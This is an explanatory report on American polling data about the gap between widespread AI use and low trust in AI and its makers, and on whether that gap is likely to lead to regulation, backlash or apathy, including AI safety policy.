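# Widespread use without trust and what it means for AI safety politics

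## What does it mean to use a technology without trusting it?

In early 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from a third in 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 people.

The use-trust gap is the difference between the share of people who use a technology and the share who trust it or its makers. Distrustful mass use occurs when a large part of the population both uses a product and distrusts it or its makers. AI is the latest possible case. The political question is whether distrustful mass use leads to strong regulation, backlash or apathy. For AI, the answer also affects the prospects of rules for the most dangerous systems, which legislators can pass more easily when voters support them.

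The usual comparisons are tobacco, social media and smartphones. Tens of millions of Americans kept smoking after they learned that cigarettes kill, and governments still taxed, labelled and restricted tobacco. Social media is the closest match as a business, since a few very large companies (some of them now AI companies) offer a free service to billions of people, many of whom complain about it. Smartphones are the comparison for a product that is hard to do without, since parents who worry about them still carry one all day.

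### The several things that polls call trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised trust polls in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). A person may trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and has to average the two judgements to answer the pollster. The problem is worse with AI, because "trust" covers judgements about quite different things.

The narrowest kind of trust is belief in the output, such as whether a chatbot's answers are right. In March 2026, 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidence in the makers is a judgement about companies' motives and conduct, and a person can think badly of a company while finding its product excellent. Confidence in government concerns whether officials can regulate AI competently.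 The effects people expect from AI are hardly a matter of trust, though headlines often treat them as one. Answers about these effects depend a good deal on whether the pollster asks about the respondent or about everyone else. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work worried that it might make their own job obsolete.

Confidence in government is the oddest of these measures, because it changes for reasons that have little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% in Pew's surveys, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The White House changed parties in between, which probably explains most of both shifts. Low confidence is also a poor guide to what people want, since someone who expects the government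 to regulate AI badly may want no regulation or much better regulation. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from a progressive polling group, reports that the public wants lawmakers to rein in AI but trusts neither party to do it.

More people trust AI systems to be useful than trust them to be safe. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study covering 47 countries, found that about 65% of people had faith in AI systems to give accurate and helpful output, while 52% believed the systems to be safe, secure and ethically sound. The researchers think this difference helps explain why people use AI for its benefits despite their misgivings.

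In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in regulators are not interchangeable. Drawing on earlier research, they also distinguish between using AI, handing decisions to it and wanting society to adopt it. For example, when Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted the tool and a human together.

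A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every day to write spreadsheet formulas and trust the output because the formulas work. The same bookkeeper might expect the chatbot to make the week easier, but suspect that the company behind it would misuse client data if it could, expect firms to stop hiring trainees soon, and have no faith in Congress to do anything about it. A poll would count this person as a satisfied customer if it asked only about accuracy, but as an opponent if it asked only about society. Such people are common. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites a November 2025 survey in which 39% of those with some or a lot of trust in AI's information still expected AI to make society worse.

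Trust in institutions also does not reliably extend to AI. Danes have high trust in their public institutions but more moderate, conditional trust in AI, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). Flanders and Nungsari cite evidence from content moderation, the policing of online posts, that distrust of human beings can even increase trust in AI.

The use-trust gap subtracts one share of the population from another, so it cannot show that the users and the distrusters are the same people. They are partly different groups. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Yet 31% of daily users and 63% of occasional users expected AI to make society worse. These figures make a much stronger case that many people use AI without trusting it if distrust means worry about society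 than if it means disbelief in AI's answers.

### What use can prove

O'Neill doubted that people distrust institutions as much as they tell pollsters. She judged trust by what people do when they have a choice. People who seriously distrust their tap water buy bottled water or boil it first, so someone who grumbles about the water company but drinks the water anyway is still placing trust in it. By that test, someone who uses a chatbot at home when they could easily use a search engine trusts the chatbot more than a survey answer would suggest.

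As O'Neill conceded, the test doesn't work where people cannot opt out. Their use is then weak evidence of either trust or distrust. Much AI use is at least partly involuntary in this way. Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Presumably few of them went looking for one. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

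Applying the argument to AI raises another difficulty. The Melbourne and KPMG study defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. Much chatbot use involves very little vulnerability. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe, or who checks every citation in a draft, risks almost nothing. Unlike drinking tap water, which is evidence of what a person thinks of the water, using a chatbot, however often, is not evidence of what that person expects AI to do to other people.

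Using AI without trusting it can mean checking its output, having no practical alternative, or benefiting personally from something one thinks is bad for the country. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports widespread private benefit. In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week. Most users were broadly positive about the experience, but 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Using AI for private benefit despite expecting public harm probably has the most political potential, because a user who quits alone gives up the benefit and barely reduces the harm. A user who simply checks the chatbot's work may want nothing from a legislature.

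### Telling regulation, backlash and apathy apart

Strong regulation means binding rules, with an enforcer and penalties, that change what companies make or how they sell it. An observer can check whether a law is in force, whether an agency or a court can punish a breach, and whether a product or a sales practice has changed as a result. A voluntary pledge by companies doesn't count because it isn't binding. A law doesn't count while a judge has suspended it, or if companies can comply without changing what they sell or how they sell it.

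Backlash is organised opposition through votes, lawsuits, boycotts or protest, whether or not it leads to new laws. It shows up in court filings, crowded planning meetings, candidates who win or lose over the issue, and customers who cancel accounts together. Anger expressed in a survey does not count as backlash on its own. Opponents need not be users of the technology. For example, many residents of a town that fights a data centre may never have used a chatbot.

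Apathy here means that people keep using a technology and complain about it in surveys, but take little political action, and there are no binding rules. The word is a little unfair, because these people may care a great deal. Some keep using a service they distrust because they see no way to change or avoid it, which scholars call digital resignation. An observer cannot see resignation directly, but can see that use is steady or rising, that few people have sued or marched, and that no statute has passed.

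These outcomes can overlap. Backlash may come before strong regulation or alongside it, or may lead nowhere. Strong regulation can also arrive with hardly any backlash when officials or courts act on their own. Much law-making falls in between, producing binding rules that are too weak to change the product and show little more than that somebody has acted.

One technology can have different political outcomes in different places at the same time. Suppose that, in one year, a county blocks a data centre after months of protest, the state legislature passes a law that only requires companies to publish a safety statement, and Congress passes nothing. That is backlash in the county, weak regulation in the state and possibly apathy in Washington. Outcomes also change over time. A single scandal can end a decade of apathy, and a higher level of government can override a lower one's strong regulation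 with its own law, which is called pre-emption. Any claim about what AI has led to therefore needs a date and a level of government.

### Favouring a rule and voting on it

In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This shows support, meaning what people favour when asked. Support differs from salience, which is how much the issue affects their votes and attention when nobody is asking. A voter can sincerely want AI companies to be licensed and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries, and a legislator who knows this can ignore licensing with little political risk.

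Ordinary poll questions tend to hide the difference. In September 2026 about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, that the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that most adults also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. People can call all of these goals very important without giving up any of them. Every goal on the list was also a goal for AI policy, so the answers don't show how important people consider AI compared with inflation or health care.

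The same survey also suggests why strong support might have little political effect. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than preferred either one. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to choose between them on that issue, however strongly they feel about it.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found too little research on how people weigh AI policy against other political issues, or on how their attitudes translate into political behaviour. They also warned that a person's lack of support for some use of AI does not clearly show what that person will do about it. Open-ended questions about the country's most important problem, and the way people vote, are better evidence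 of how much AI matters to people politically.

### What counts as AI safety policy

AI safety policy consists of rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Such harm might come from a biological weapon made with an AI system's help, a large cyberattack, or a system that its developers can no longer control. The rules bind the few companies that build these systems and apply mostly before anyone gets hurt. Developers might have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents to an authority, or hold back a release until they can show that the model is safe.

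Dreksler and colleagues collected early polls on rules of this kind. In July 2023, 65% of US voters supported requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release, and 64% supported licences, evaluations and audits. The pollsters first gave respondents an argument for and an argument against each policy, which may have shifted the answers.

Most of the other rules that people have in mind when they call for AI regulation have different targets.

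| Concern | Typical rules | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm (AI safety policy) | Tests before release, incident reports, limits on release | Developers of the most capable models |
| Data centres | Building permits, limits on water use, electricity charges | Site owners and utilities |
| Children | Age checks, limits on companion chatbots | Companies that offer chatbots to the public |
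| Jobs | Notice of layoffs, limits on automated management | Employers |
| Deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) | Labels, removal on request, bans in political advertising | Publishers, campaigns and online platforms |

Distrust of AI can build support for one kind of regulation without building support for others. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks and other uses of it will eliminate jobs, including his own. A rule on driverless freight would address that worry, but a law requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone make bioweapons would not. A legislator could therefore fully satisfy Theusch without regulating the most capable systems.

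Opposition to data centres raises the same problem. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so some opponents may also fear the technology. But all three are complaints about the building, and a company could address them with its own power plant and a quieter cooling system.

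The categories overlap. A moratorium on data centres could slow the training of powerful models even if its backers cared only about their electricity bills. Counting it as AI safety policy would still be a mistake, because its supporters could lose interest once their bills fell. It would also be a mistake to read too much into a poll item that sounds like safety. Eight in ten Americans want the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a priority. That could mean stopping a system from escaping its developers, but to someone who has just had a scan, it could mean having a doctor look at the result.

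## How large is the gap between AI use and trust?

In American surveys published in 2026, the gap between AI use and trust ranges from 12 to 48 percentage points. Most of that variation comes from how pollsters word the question about trust.

The gap is widest in Quinnipiac University's poll of 1,397 adults, conducted by phone on March 19–23, 2026. About 69% had used AI for at least one purpose, but 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. The gap is narrowest in NORC's November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults, in which 62% used AI in their personal lives and 50% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in the information it provides.

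The two polls differ because they count the middle answer differently. A person who finds chatbots right about half the time would probably tell Quinnipiac "only some of the time" and count as a sceptic, but tell NORC "some trust" and count as trusting. Nearly half of the respondents in each poll gave the middle answer, so the size of the gap depends mainly on how the pollster counts them. Opinion did not collapse between the two polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April of that year that 22% trusted AI most or almost all of the time, practically the same as in 2026.

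Other surveys fall in between. YouGov (2026), polling with *The Economist* on February 13–16, found that 63% had used AI and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 72% had used a major AI tool and 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers filled quotas instead of drawing respondents at random from the population (a nonprobability sample), so its percentages are less reliable than those of Quinnipiac or NORC.

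| Survey | Have used AI | Trust it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | 62% | 50% (some or a lot of trust in its information) | 12 |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | 72% | 46% (confident it acts in the public interest) | 26 |
| YouGov, February 2026 | 63% | 35% (at least a fair amount of trust) | 28 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 69% | 21% (trust its information most or almost all of the time) | 48 |

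Estimates of use vary too. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), based on a March poll with the research group Epoch AI, found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Two months later, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% used large language models. Their figure had taken more than a year to rise from 52%, so a 15-point jump in two months is implausible. Differences in definitions and samples probably explain most of the gap between the two polls.

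### Confidence in companies, government and parties

On most measures, people trust the institutions around AI less than they trust its output. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

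Many people, however, have not made up their minds about those developing AI. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 5% said yes and 47% said no, but 46% did not know enough to say. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are much better known and quite unpopular, but people formed their views of both men long before chatbots.

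The political parties are no more trusted on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. In Navigator Research's October poll, 44% either trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, well above the 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

### What has changed since 2023

Use has grown quickly. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Until it changed the question in 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. The change can't explain a rise of this size, because Pew already counted people who hadn't heard of it as non-users.

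Attitudes have changed less steadily. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The public therefore appears to be turning against AI if the comparison starts in 2025, but its views have hardly changed since 2023.

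Opinion on Pew's long-running question about AI in daily life has barely moved in the past year. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier. The share who were more excited than concerned went from 10% to 9%.

Quinnipiac is the best source on whether the gap has widened, because it asked about use, trust and harm in both 2025 and 2026. The share of people who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%, while trust in AI's information stayed flat. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Part of that increase probably came from people forming a view for the first time, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four. Rutgers also found that use rose, from 50% in late 2024 to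 72%, while confidence stayed flat, although the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. The gap has therefore grown mostly because more people use AI, and much less because people stopped trusting it.

One survey found that AI use fell rather than rose. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a panel surveyed in spring and again in summer, with 93% of members retained. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Near-daily use fell most steeply among adults under 30, so school and university holidays may account for some of the drop.

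### Are the users and the distrusters the same people?

If two groups make up large enough shares of the same population, they must overlap. Suppose 70 people in a village of 100 own a car and 60 own a bicycle. Only 30 people have no car, so at least 30 of the bicycle owners must also own a car. In general, if a share *a* of a population has one trait and a share *b* has another, at least *a* + *b* − 1 has both. If *a* + *b* is 1 or less, the two groups may not overlap at all.

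Quinnipiac asked all adults about both use and trust, so the method applies. In its poll, 76% thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Another question showed that 69% had used AI, after excluding the 27% who volunteered that they never had and the 4% who gave no answer. These shares add up to 145%, so at least 45% of adults must have used AI and also distrust it. This result depends on treating "only some of the time" as distrust. If only the 27% who answered "hardly ever" are counted, the sum falls to 96% and no overlap is guaranteed.

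Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% expect AI to harm society. These shares add up to less than 100%, so the people who expect harm could, in principle, all be non-users. Among adults under 30, the shares are 66% and 48%, so at least 14% of that age group must both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society.

Cross-tabulations, which break down one survey answer by another, can be used to estimate how many adults use AI and are also pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, how often they had used AI in the past month and what effect they expected it to have on the United States over the next ten years. The estimate comes from multiplying the size of each usage group by the share of pessimists in it.

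| AI use in the past month | Share of adults | Expect a negative effect | Pessimists in this group, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 54% | 11% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 34% | 29% | 10% |

About 28% of adults had therefore used AI in the past month and expected it to harm the country. That is more than 70 million people, and about seven in ten of those who expected harm. NORC's question about AI's effect on society gives a similar result, with about 30% of adults both using AI in their personal lives and expecting it to make society worse.

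The same calculation gives a smaller overlap for NORC's question about information. About 21% of adults use AI in their personal lives and have little or no trust in what it tells them, compared with the 31% expected if use and distrust were unrelated. The Annenberg overlap of 28% is close to the 31% expected if use were unrelated to pessimism about AI's effect on the country. People who disbelieve AI's answers tend to avoid using it, but expecting it to harm the country seems to deter far fewer people.

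The group of distrustful users is smallest when people are asked whether they like AI in general. In Navigator Research's October poll, 45% of Americans had an unfavourable view of AI, and 35% of those people reported using it, or about 16% of adults. On every measure with a cross-tabulation, many adults use AI despite distrusting it, but their share ranges from about one in six to three in ten.

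### Younger adults use it more and expect worse

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the sharpest contrast between groups:

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

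Young adults have only recently become more pessimistic about AI than adults overall. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. By 2026, the share had risen to 47%, eight points above the overall figure. In the last year, the share of under-30s who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

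In Quinnipiac's poll, 26% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. Yet 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, more than any older generation, so their complaint isn't mainly about the quality of AI's answers. Many of them are looking for a first job or have only just found one.

Using AI more does not necessarily make people more optimistic about it. In Pew's 2024 survey, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap had closed by 2026, but 33% of women still expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and only 17% for the better (Pew Research Center, 2026). Men were about evenly split. Asian Americans are an exception to the general pessimism. Seven in ten use chatbots, and they are about twice as likely to expect AI to affect them personally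 for the better as for the worse.

The other half of the population stays away more from lack of interest than from distrust. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

### Frequent users are calmer, but only about some things

In nearly every survey, people who use AI a lot are less gloomy about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a good effect on the country and 29% expected a bad one. Non-users were six times as likely to expect a bad effect as a good one. In Gallup's *AI*, an earlier survey, 71% of daily users of generative AI considered it just another technological advance that people would learn to use well, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

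Gallup concluded that acceptance might follow as use expanded. That could happen if familiarity reassures people, but it may be that optimists take up AI sooner and use it more. These surveys can't separate the two explanations because they compare different people at one point in time. Since Gallup drew that conclusion, use has grown and its yearly survey with Bentley has turned more negative, which is at least some evidence against the idea that familiarity leads to acceptance.

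How much calmer heavy users are than non-users also depends on the subject. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of non-users and 31% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for education, but the shares were nearly the same for employment (58% and 57%) and personal privacy (68% and 69%). Using a chatbot every day may show someone that it explains algebra well, but not what the company does with the conversation or whether an employer will hire fewer people. Rutgers likewise found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same share as in the whole population.

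People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was more likely to trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (25% against 12%), but also more likely to think that the people leading AI's development did not represent their interests (64% against 29%). These respondents may know less than they think. When Rutgers tested people on 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right, one percentage point above the average.

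Regular users also have doubts about their own use of AI. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of large language model users at least sometimes felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39% thought they were growing too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated.

People act on AI's answers in ways that suggest more trust than they report to pollsters. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) covers a late-May Morning Consult poll in which more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. About as many had used AI for medical information. By O'Neill's test of what people do when they have a choice, these people trusted the particular answer they used, even if they don't trust AI in general.

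### The recovery in October 2026

The main evidence that AI's reputation is improving comes from Navigator Research. In September 2026, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By October 1–5, the figures were 46% and 45%. Favourability had only partly recovered, as Navigator Research had found it at 49% in December 2025. Over the same ten months, the share of Americans using AI every week rose seven points to 56%.

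The October improvement was concentrated in a few groups. Unfavourable views among Republicans fell from 48% to 39%, and men aged 55 and over went from 10 points net unfavourable to 12 points net favourable. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had hosted the heads of technology companies, argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Republicans may have been following the president, although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order. The 22-point swing among older men could also be partly sampling noise, because they are a small subgroup and the change happened in one month.

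Partisan shifts like this can leave the national average unchanged. In Rutgers' surveys, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and summer 2026. Among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%, and the overall figure stayed at about 46%. The October thaw also did not follow any change in views about the speed of AI development. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly.

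### AI's standing next to phones and social media

YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens from its opt-in panel about several technologies between February 18 and March 1, 2026. Americans rate AI much more like social media than like phones or the internet:

| Technology | Positive effect on society | Positive effect on own life |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77% | 72% |
| Internet | 65% | 72% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 66% |
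| Television | 56% | 55% |
| AI | 29% | 30% |
| Social media | 26% | 35% |

Social media has a worse reputation than AI. While 53% thought social media's effect on society was negative, 43% thought the same of AI, and more people were neutral or unsure about AI. For both, slightly more people reported a good effect on their own lives than a bad one (30% against 26% for AI, 35% against 30% for social media), but a clear plurality for AI and a majority for social media saw harm to society. About six in ten or more Americans consider smartphones good both for society and for themselves, which suggests that phones are a weak example of a distrusted product, even though people complain about them.

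### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the most sceptical people in the world about AI, but scepticism is common in other countries too. Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, reviewed a 2025 Pew survey in which concern outweighed excitement in every country surveyed except Israel and South Korea. Other English-speaking countries came close to the American level of concern.

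Attitudes to AI seem to depend more on national income than on trust in institutions. In polling by Ipsos for Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, respondents in every country with an income per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland, where people trust their governments more than Americans do, were among the most cautious countries. Singapore was the exception, both rich and optimistic. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries offers possible explanations, though they are hard to test. Workers in poorer countries may see AI as a way to make up for missing skills, while those in richer countries have more experience of information technology's risks and more office jobs that AI could take over.

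High trust in institutions does not reliably bring high AI use either. Danes have high trust in public institutions, yet Microsoft estimates cited by Economics Observatory put AI use below 30% in Denmark, compared with around 35% in Britain and above 60% in Singapore. Danes may therefore have a smaller use-trust gap than Americans simply because fewer of them use AI.

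## Why do people use what they distrust, and do they oppose rules on it?

More than 70 million American adults use AI while expecting it to harm the country. Whether they would welcome or resist rules on AI depends partly on why they use it. People who value chatbots could lose something through regulation, but those who use them only because everyone else does might be glad of a law that let them all stop.

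### Usefulness despite doubts

The simplest reason people use AI they distrust is that they still find it useful. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 70% of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI, and that 77% used it. In its focus groups, several people turned to AI to save money on health care. An uninsured woman in North Carolina sent ChatGPT pictures of her freckles and asked whether her symptoms called for a doctor. She could do this without a high opinion of OpenAI, as long as she thought the answer was better than nothing and cheaper than an appointment.

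Users like her have a reason to oppose a rule that makes the product worse or more expensive for them, but not a rule on how the company stores data, which they may well support if they distrust the company. People who find a product useful are therefore selective about regulation, and their answer to a general question about "regulating AI" may not show which rules they would oppose.

### Addiction and regret

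Smokers are the clearest case of people who keep using a product they regret starting. In *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong et al., 2004), a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, about 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they could do it over again. The share was almost the same in every country. Regret was more common among those who felt more addicted, had tried to quit more often, or worried about their future health. The researchers took this widespread regret as evidence against some economists' view that people who start and continue smoking are doing what is best for themselves.

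Knowing that a smoker regrets starting is not enough to know what she wants from the government now. She might favour any rule that keeps her children from starting but resent a tax on the cigarettes she buys. Or she might support the tax because she hopes it will make her quit. Either position is compatible with regret, so researchers can only find out which she holds by asking her directly about particular rules.

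### Collective traps

A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. For example, a student might value a month on a social media app at minus $20, compared with a world without the app, because it takes up her evenings. A month as the only one of her friends without it would be worse, at minus $70. She would demand $50 to quit alone, but would pay $20 for the app to disappear. An economist who looked only at the $50 would conclude that the app makes her better off by that amount.

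*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes this in general terms. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's benefit from using a free product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the benefit of staying off it while those others stay on. Both are measured relative to a world where nobody uses the product. A user who quits alone loses *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and the product's existence is worth *u*(1, *X*) to that user. The user is in a trap if the first quantity is positive and the second is negative, which can happen only if the product hurts people who don't use it.

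The researchers then tried to measure both quantities among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students first chose between keeping their account active and deactivating it for four weeks for various sums of money, while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then made the same choice assuming that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they chose whether all of those accounts, including their own, should be deactivated together, and how much money they would give up or demand for that. A computer would draw the actual offer at random, so students had a financial reason to answer honestly.

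| Average over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the others had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| What non-users would pay for the users to quit | $65 | $39 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit. The difference between the two averages suggests that being left out of TikTok for four weeks would cost a typical user about $79 more than four weeks in which nobody had it. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

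Students might have given these answers because they dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users wanted a good deal of money to accept those apps being shut down for everyone, so general hostility to technology can't explain the social media results.

The TikTok result is stronger than the Instagram one, since the median Instagram user would still have wanted about $10 to accept a shutdown for everyone. Even for TikTok, only 33% of users preferred a world without it when the researchers asked them hypothetically. The samples also leaned towards people who were willing to leave. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed.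 The mass shutdown never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. The experiment is good evidence that many students are in a trap, but it gives a poor estimate of how many.

Trapped users could be the best supporters of regulation, even though they look like loyal customers. But they would need a rule that binds everyone. On average, the students valued being on the app when few of their fellow students used it, so if they all just promised to leave, each would have a reason to go back. A warning label would not help them much, because they already know what they dislike about the product.

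### Resignation

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds* describes a 2015 survey which suggested that most Americans gave up personal data because they believed companies would collect it anyway. Marketers have long offered a different explanation, that people are making a fair trade of their data for discounts and free services.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, regard digital resignation as a rational response to constant surveillance rather than carelessness. They also argue that companies benefit from this feeling of helplessness and encourage it through their routine practices. A privacy policy that few people can understand, followed by a button that everyone has to click, probably makes people feel helpless whether or not anyone planned it.

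According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, the share of Americans who were resigned rose from 58% in 2015 to 74% in the researchers' later work, while only 14% believed they could trust companies to use data with their interests in mind. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, surveyed 2,014 adult internet users and found that 80% felt they had little control over what marketers could learn about them. The same share agreed that what companies know about them could harm them.

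Resigned users behave the same way as satisfied customers, so companies can present that behaviour as consent. These users would probably welcome a rule if a legislature passed one. But people who think complaining is pointless won't attend public hearings, and a legislator who waits for complaints may never hear from those who most want help. Resignation can therefore produce high support for regulation in polls but very little pressure on legislators to pass it.

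### Use that people did not choose

Some people use AI because their employer tells them to, or because a company has built it into something they already used. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that Americans are hostile to AI partly because they feel it is being forced on them. He points to companies that press workers to use AI tools, partly because financial markets reward quick adoption, and to Google's search engine, where people who want traditional results need workarounds. The essay doesn't measure how much AI use is involuntary.

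Employers can also lead people to resign themselves to tools they distrust. *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation?* (Bagger, 2021) studied employees whose companies had adopted Workplace, Facebook's social network for offices. Employees who object to such a tool can't easily delete their accounts, because they might miss instructions from a manager.

Involuntary users have the least to lose from regulation, since they would often be content with less of the product. Many might be satisfied with an off switch or a right to refuse AI tools at work. A government could grant both without restricting the most powerful systems.

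### Consumers as the companies' allies

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) gives the best argument for expecting users to oppose regulation. It argues that politicians fear the anger of voters who would lose something they use every day. Culpepper and Thelen call the influence this gives companies "platform power". Companies often have this power without making any effort, because politicians expect the anger and leave the product alone. Political scientists usually explain business power by lobbying and donations, or by the fear that companies will take jobs and investment elsewhere. Neither explanation fits Google or Facebook very well. They employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own services because of a new law.

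The alliance between users and companies can break when an issue sets their interests against each other, as a scandal over personal data does. It can also break when people start to judge the product as citizens, by its effect on the country, instead of as consumers.

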